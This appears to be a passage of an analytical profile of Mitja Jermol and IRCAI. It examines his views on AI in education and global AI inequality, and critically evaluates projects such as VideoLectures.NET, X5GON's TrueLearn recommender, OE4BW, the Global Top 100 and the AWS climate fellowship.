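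The Asia-Europe Foundation, which co-organised the conference, summarised Jermol's opening remarks (ASEF, 2025). He said that education was moving from rule-based to adaptive systems, and from delivering content to building people's capabilities. He recommended judging AI by "3 Cs" (credibility, capacity and captured value) and by H.E.A.R.T. (human agency, equity, accountability, reliability and transparency). The summary does not define these terms. "Captured value" is a business expression, and it is unclear who is supposed to capture the value.

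Some of these ideas were already in the 2021 slides, which included an "adaptive (social) learning environment" and a move away from delivering content. The slides also described loneliness and lack of encouragement as serious obstacles. Jermol never presented software as the purpose of education, and his programme, Open Education for a Better World, already relied on human mentors.

The audience also explains some of the difference. Engineers at a lecture on educational technology want to know what the systems do, while teachers will be glad to hear that they still matter. IRCAI was also repeating UNESCO's message of that autumn, that AI in education must be ethical, inclusive and in line with human rights, so a deputy director could be expected to say something similar.

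But the audience can't explain everything. In 2025 Jermol also spoke on a panel at OERcamp.global, an event for people who work on open education, much like his 2020 audience. OERcamp (2025) lists his contribution as "Learning with AI: Power On, Hazards Noted". A title is weak evidence, but his earlier titles for such audiences didn't mention hazards.

Jermol's emphasis most likely changed because AI itself changed. The software he showed in 2021 mostly found, translated and recommended materials, which students still had to read. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, any pupil could get a finished essay in seconds. Someone could consistently welcome the earlier tools and worry about the later ones. Jermol seems to have kept the same goal, and he has not publicly withdrawn the earlier vision.

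Some of Jermol's colleagues are more sceptical. In May 2026 IRCAI marked the first year of another UNESCO Chair on the ethics of AI and education, which Wayne Holmes of IRCAI holds with Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National University. They launched a *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education* at the event. Jermol spoke that day about IRCAI's renewal, and there is no record of how far he agrees with them.

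### AI development in the richest countries

Ricciardi also asked whether AI in schools could reduce inequality by including the systems of less advanced countries. "Absolutely," Jermol said, citing UNESCO's description of education as a human right that helps people out of poverty. He said the main obstacle is that AI development is concentrated in the richest countries and "risks widening the gap between developed and underdeveloped ...".

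AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) collected data on more than 500 large AI computing systems. The United States had about 75% of their total computing power and China 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but no plausible correction would put Africa or Latin America near the top. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable new models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from Europe.

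These figures show that leading AI development is concentrated in two very large countries, which suggests that "the richest countries" is a slightly inaccurate description. China builds many leading models, although its income per person is far below western Europe's. Most rich countries build very few, including Jermol's own, Slovenia, which also depends on the two large countries even if it can afford the subscriptions.

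AI is used more widely than it is developed, but still unevenly. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in half a year. These are rough estimates, because Microsoft sells AI and relies partly on data from its own products, but they are consistent with Jermol's fear that the gap will widen.

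An optimist could reply that poorer countries do not need to build leading models, because they can use cheap ones. Developers in China and elsewhere release models with weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) that anyone can download and adapt. According to the *AI Index*, the best of these trailed the best closed models by 8% on a popular ranking in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell about 280-fold in two years. Microsoft researchers estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot with downloadable weights, two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

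For schools, this is a strong reply, because a ministry of education in a poor country could adapt such a model to a local language and run it without paying a foreign company for every question. The reply is weaker on who decides what AI becomes. The downloadable models come from the same few countries, and their developers can stop releasing them. Many pupils could not use even a free model. The International Telecommunication Union's *Facts and Figures 2025* put internet use at 94% of people in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. Small models can run offline, but they still need a device and electricity.

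Jermol did not discuss downloadable models in the interview. His 2021 slides proposed an assistant built on "open source and open knowledge AI", but he wrote that before models like today's were widely available, so the proposal is not evidence of his views on them.

### What he asks of international organisations

Jermol said that the EU, the African Union, the Council of Europe, the OECD, UNESCO and the UN had recognised the problem of unequal development and were "actively discussing solutions". He called for "concrete and timely action" but did not say what each body should do, or by when.

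This is vague, because the six have very different powers. UNESCO and the OECD mostly issue recommendations. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU makes law, and the first bans in its AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025, the day before Italia Oggi published the interview. One of them forbids most uses of AI to read emotions in schools. The Act also classes software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, even when a school uses the results only to guide a pupil's learning. That class would probably include the competence calculations and automatic learning paths in Jermol's lectures. It would be useful to know whether he agrees with the rule.

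None of those laws would give poorer countries any computing power, so he had reason to be impatient. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, made a more definite proposal in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, for a shared global facility to give countries fairer access to computing power. The report found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Jermol might well support such a facility, but he has not said so in these talks.

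He was more definite about young people, telling Italia Oggi that pupils should have "opportunities and tools" to help shape teaching methods and the policies that affect them. He called the Milan summit a model for other countries and thought that UNESCO Chairs were well placed to organise such cooperation. This proposal suits his position better than an appeal to six international organisations, because a Chair can bring pupils and officials together.

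His more recent appearances add little on governance. Italy's ministry listed him as a speaker at its next summit, in Naples in October 2025. On 17 September 2026 he was due to speak at an online session on AI, publishing and trust, which IRCAI organised with the Frankfurt Book Fair. Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Truth or Fake?* (2026), which announced the session, lists misinformation and cultural diversity as topics but does not show what he said.

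Jermol's interviews, slides and the published accounts of his lectures contain no statement on catastrophic risk from AI, on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on regulating the companies that build the leading models.

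## Projects in open learning and sustainable development, and their results

The oldest and simplest project that Jermol runs is a website of filmed lectures. It predates IRCAI, his UNESCO Chair and his job at the Jožef Stefan Institute.

### VideoLectures.NET

VideoLectures.NET dates from 2001, about two years before Jermol joined the institute, so he probably did not start it. The World Summit Award's *Videolectures.Net* lists the Center for Knowledge Transfer, which he heads, as the producer. IRCAI's team now runs the site.

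VideoLectures.Net crews film talks at scientific conferences, workshops and summer schools, then line up the slides with the video. Editors choose and classify the lectures, taking users' comments into account, according to Creative Commons' *Case Studies/Videolectures.Net*. The library holds thousands of hours of recordings, which anyone can watch for free.

The library's default licence lets people copy and share a lecture if they credit the source, but it forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. A teacher in Ghana could show an English lecture in class but could not publish a shortened version dubbed into Twi. UNESCO's definition of open educational resources requires permission to adapt, so most of the library probably falls outside it, even though the library helped to establish a Chair in the subject. The restrictions are defensible because the speakers are researchers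 presenting their own work, and many might refuse to be filmed if strangers could re-edit their talks.

The site won a World Summit Award in 2009, and in 2013 a jury picked it as one of the eight best of the previous decade's 200 winners. An Austrian non-profit organisation runs the competition within the framework of the UN's summit on the information society, although the Jožef Stefan Institute's headline, *United Nations and UNESCO to award VideoLectures.Net best educational product* (2013), makes the award sound like a prize from the UN itself.

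By February 2013, VideoLectures.NET carried 1,755 videos from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which viewers had opened 1,039,691 times, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *OCW video redistributor vidolectures.net named best e-science technology product* (2013). That is just under 600 views per video, a respectable audience for university lectures that MIT also offered elsewhere. These figures don't measure what viewers learned, and they may count someone who left after ten seconds the same as someone who watched to the end.

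The library's clearest result may be the UNESCO Chair. OER World Map, a directory of open education projects, describes the Chair as following from the site's success.

### X5GON and the TrueLearn model

Learners can find it hard to locate the right lecture in a large library. X5GON, an EU-funded project, tried to solve this problem across many libraries at once. The five Xs stand for "cross", because the system was meant to work across media, cultures, languages, subjects and websites.

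The software first collected open materials from different sites. It transcribed the videos and translated the transcripts into other languages. It then linked the words to Wikipedia articles, so that a Slovene lecture on *verjetnost* and an English one on probability pointed to the same concept. Finally, it recommended materials to each learner. An error in transcribing a technical term could link a lecture to the wrong article.

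Jermol's 2021 slides on an "intelligent assistant" describe almost the same sequence, and his institute worked on the project. *TrueLearn* (Bulathwela, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of the project's recommender, sets out the method. Its four authors included John Shawe-Taylor, IRCAI's director, but not Jermol.

Their model estimates what people know without testing them. It represents a learner's knowledge of each Wikipedia concept as a bell curve, with the best estimate at the centre and the width showing the uncertainty. People are more likely to stay with material close to their level, since they get bored if it is too easy and lost if it is too hard. In the simplest form, the chance of engagement is P(|k − d| < m), where k is the learner's knowledge, d is the level of the material and m is the largest gap the learner will tolerate.

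Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. The model represents Ana's knowledge of probability as a bell curve centred on 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and assumes she will stay with a lecture if its level is within 1 of her own. She will therefore stay with a lecture at level 5.5 if her true level is between 4.5 and 6.5. About 62% of the curve lies in that range, so the model gives her a 62% chance of staying. For a lecture at level 7.5 the chance is only 7%, so the software recommends the easier one.

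After Ana watches it, the model removes the parts of the curve below 4.5 and above 6.5 and fits a new bell curve to the rest. The centre moves up to about 5.36 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.53. The chance for a lecture at level 6 rises from 48% to 75%.

If she had left early, the centre would have dropped to about 4.4 and the curve would have become wider. The lecture was slightly above her estimated level, so "too hard" is a likelier explanation than "too easy". The model cannot consider a third explanation, that her phone rang. (The real model allows for random variation and for lectures that cover several concepts.)

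Bulathwela and colleagues built a large dataset of video lectures to test their algorithms and reported "clear promise". The tests measured how well the model predicted engagement. They could not measure whether learners understood a subject any better afterwards, and a recommender may keep people watching without teaching them well.

The approach has an advantage over the heavy data collection described in Jermol's slides. *TrueLearn* (2023), which presents a free software library based on the same models, notes that they need little data and rely only on the individual learner's actions. Because the concepts are Wikipedia topics, learners can also check the software's estimate of what they know and see where it is wrong.

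X5GON seems to have had less success than its recommender. In 2022 it applied to IRCAI's own Global Top 100 and received the lowest of four grades, "Early stage", in the published list. The 2023 library's models were then being used to help build a platform for open materials, so at least the research continued. It is unclear whether many learners use X5GON today. General AI models can now transcribe, translate and explain a lecture on request, which makes much of what the project built less distinctive than it was in 2019.

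### Open Education for a Better World

Open Education for a Better World (OE4BW) is the project most closely identified with Jermol. It names him and Tanja Urbančič as its initiators, and IRCAI now coordinates it.

People who want to make open teaching materials propose a project linked to the Sustainable Development Goals. The organisers match each accepted team with a volunteer mentor, who works with them online for several months. Taking part is free. According to *Let's build a better world! OE4BW 2025 call out*, earlier teams had produced courses, textbooks, toolkits and mobile apps.

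The eighth round, in 2025, received 125 proposals and accepted 92, according to IRCAI's *Advancing Open Education* (2025). They involved 160 developers from 26 countries, with 90 mentors. The organisers grouped the projects into 11 subject "hubs", four on teaching itself and only two on AI. Applications closed in January, and the teams' online conference, Eduscope, took place in November.

The programme has almost twice as many participants as in 2020, and it still has almost one mentor for every project. This would be an expensive way to teach if the mentors were paid. The programme has to find another volunteer for nearly every new project, whereas a recommender can serve a million people for little more than it costs to serve a thousand. The organisers are aware of the problem. OERcamp's *Open for the SDGs! Best practices from the OE4BW network* (2025) announced a session on finding the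 partners and resources to keep the programme going.

Before 2025, OE4BW had supported more than 450 projects, with 537 participants from 45 countries. IRCAI does not say how many of those projects produced a finished, usable resource. The developers have other jobs, and some surely gave up. A ninth round opened for 2026, but IRCAI's news list had no figures for it by November.

Even a full count of finished courses would not show whether teachers and pupils used them. The organisers could learn a good deal by asking former participants, two years later, whether anyone outside their own institution had taught with the material or adapted it. Even without such a survey, a developer who spends months making an open textbook with an experienced OE4BW mentor probably learns how to make one, whether or not anyone uses the book.

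### The Global Top 100

IRCAI's other large collection of projects is the Global Top 100, a list of AI projects that it considers relevant to the SDGs. IRCAI did not train the people behind these projects. Members of its programme committees, its journal's editorial board and its business council review the entries. Jermol chairs one of the programme committees, so he may have been a reviewer, but IRCAI does not say who reviewed which entries.

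Anyone can enter, and teams can nominate themselves. For the 2025 edition, IRCAI asked for a strong AI component, a measurable contribution to at least one goal, responsible practices and the potential for tangible results by the end of the year. It later extended the deadline from 1 October to 15 November, so the last applicants had about six weeks to produce those results. Selected projects get a certificate and a digital badge, and IRCAI offers to introduce the more advanced ones to companies, public bodies and funders.

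Orlic and Polajnar (2026) write in *Top 100 2025* that IRCAI issues the call "each year", but there have been three editions, in 2021, 2022 and 2025. IRCAI's *Top 100* (2026) reports that the latest drew applicants from over 30 countries and announces "100 responsible, scalable, and sustainable projects". The published list has only about 86 entries for 2025: 14 graded Outstanding, 36 Excellent, 17 Promising and 19 Early stage.

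Some of the best entries address problems that Jermol has talked about for years. uLearn, from Nigeria, generates science and mathematics lessons in Nigerian languages. Ishara AI, from Kenya, translates between Kenyan Sign Language, text and speech. Child Growth Monitor, from Germany, detects malnutrition in small children from phone video.

The grades are hard to interpret. Amy.app, a New Zealand education project, was graded Excellent in 2021 and Early stage in 2022. Bitskout, from Estonia, fell from Promising to Early stage in the same period. Projects do not normally return to an earlier stage, so the reviewers must have changed their standards, seen a weaker application or disagreed with the previous reviewers. The "Early stage" grade also conflates a project's quality with how far it has developed.

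IRCAI's independence as a judge is also open to question. Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, ran a challenge with IRCAI and Amazon in 2024 and 2025, and IRCAI then gave Zindi an Outstanding grade and a special mention. Zindi has more than 90,000 learners and may well have deserved both, but IRCAI was judging a partner. X5GON's low grade is some evidence that connections to IRCAI do not guarantee a good result.

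None of this is evidence that the projects help achieve the goals. Teams describe in their applications what they have built and hope to do, and they have an incentive to describe it favourably. To find out whether Child Growth Monitor reduces malnutrition, someone would have to compare districts where health workers use it with similar districts where they do not. Detecting more cases would not reduce malnutrition if the families still had no food.

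IRCAI says the 2025 projects show "clearer evidence of impact across all 17 SDGs". Orlic and Polajnar explain that a revised framework gave more weight to how projects measure their contribution, and that reviewers judged impact through key performance indicators or through systems that improve them. This is a better test than asking whether an idea sounds useful. But IRCAI has not published the indicators alongside the grades, and a team's own indicators can rise for reasons unrelated to its software. Orlic and Polajnar also say their announcement is meant to gain "positive press reviews and public exposure".

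The projects use the list in the same way. Climate Policy Radar, which makes climate laws searchable, announced after receiving an Excellent grade that it was among "the world's most promising projects" using AI for the goals. Telling funders this may help a small team in Nairobi or Lagos a great deal, and that is probably the list's main benefit.

### The Compute for Climate Fellowship

The centre gives more substantial help through the Compute for Climate Fellowship, which it founded in 2023 with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Jermol does not appear to be involved. The five chairs for 2026 are three AWS employees, an academic from University College London and IRCAI's chief operating officer, Davor Orlic.

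Young climate and energy companies apply to the Compute for Climate Fellowship with an idea that needs a lot of computing. Each winner can receive up to $200,000 in AWS credits and has about three months to build a proof of concept, with advice from AWS and IRCAI mentors. According to IRCAI's *Compute for Climate Fellowship 2026*, the companies keep all rights to what they build.

The first round of the Compute for Climate Fellowship supported four companies. The 2024 round supported eight, chosen from more than 100 applications across 22 countries, according to Amazon's *Compute for Climate Fellowship announces eight new startups* (2024). The 2025 round had 23 winners from over 370 applications, as IRCAI's *Compute for Climate Fellowship 2025* reports. On 30 November 2026, IRCAI and AWS announced ten more (IRCAI, 2026).

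Lucke, Ismail and de Chateauvieux (2026), in *AWS opens applications for the Compute for Climate Fellowship 2026*, describe earlier winners as "making a global impact", but most of their examples are work in progress. Asoba, in South Africa, is building software for small power grids, and Realta Fusion, in the United States, has used fellowship credits to simulate plasma in a fusion device. Three months is too short to expect a prototype to have cut emissions, but 35 companies have now been through the programme, and AWS and IRCAI could report how many of the prototypes became products and what happened to the rest.

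The case for a centre under UNESCO's auspices relying on a large cloud company is practical. Slovenia pays for IRCAI's basic operation and is unlikely to give foreign startups $2 million of computing. If AI development is too concentrated in rich countries, as Jermol told Italia Oggi, then free computing for a company in South Africa helps a little to correct that. Orlic's published comments are more general. In Amazon's *IRCAI and AWS select 23 new startups*, he speaks of "deepening public-private partnerships" between industry, government and research to use AI for climate action.

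Amazon benefits too. Credits cost it less than their face value, companies that build on AWS may find it awkward to leave, and UNESCO's name appears in the publicity. One of the seven subject areas for 2026 includes making data centres more efficient, which would help the climate and also lower Amazon's bills. Amazon's staff also hold a majority of the chairs. Because AWS supplies the credits, it can decide how large the programme is. It planned to offer up to $4 million through its *Compute for Climate Fellowship* in 2025, and the figure for 2026 was half that.

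This dependence is limited, because the credits go to the startups and there is no sign that IRCAI needs Amazon's money to stay open. It would become a problem if a government asked IRCAI for advice on cloud contracts or data centres' energy use, since Amazon has a large interest in both. Lucke and colleagues say that all the prototypes will follow UNESCO's guidelines for assessing the ethical effects of AI, but those guidelines apply to what the startups build, so IRCAI would need a separate safeguard for its relationship with AWS.

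### The circular economy committee

In IRCAI's environmental work, Jermol chairs the committee on AI and the circular economy, an economy that keeps materials in use through repair, reuse and recycling. In its description of the committee, IRCAI argues that people are exploiting the Earth too fast and that the main cause is human behaviour, which AI can help to "change and positively influence".

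The statement is IRCAI's, but it appears directly above Jermol's name and he presumably accepts it. It also fits his background, since the biography below it lists the psychology of learning first among his interests. After years of trying to motivate students with software, he might well hope that software could also persuade people to waste less.

IRCAI cites no study for the claim and does not say whose behaviour it means. An app that tells people which bin to use is fairly harmless. A system that learns people's weaknesses and uses those weaknesses to make them shop less would be much more effective, but also much harder to reconcile with Jermol's advice to pupils to "question everything". The difference is largely whether people know what the software is designed to make them do and can refuse.

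IRCAI's own projects also suggest that consumers may be the wrong place to start. The fellowship's circular economy category mostly covers industry, with examples such as low-carbon cement, new materials and mineral tracing. Smartex, a Portuguese company that won a fellowship and appears in the Top 100, uses cameras to spot faults in cloth while a factory is making it. This prevents waste without requiring shoppers to change their behaviour.
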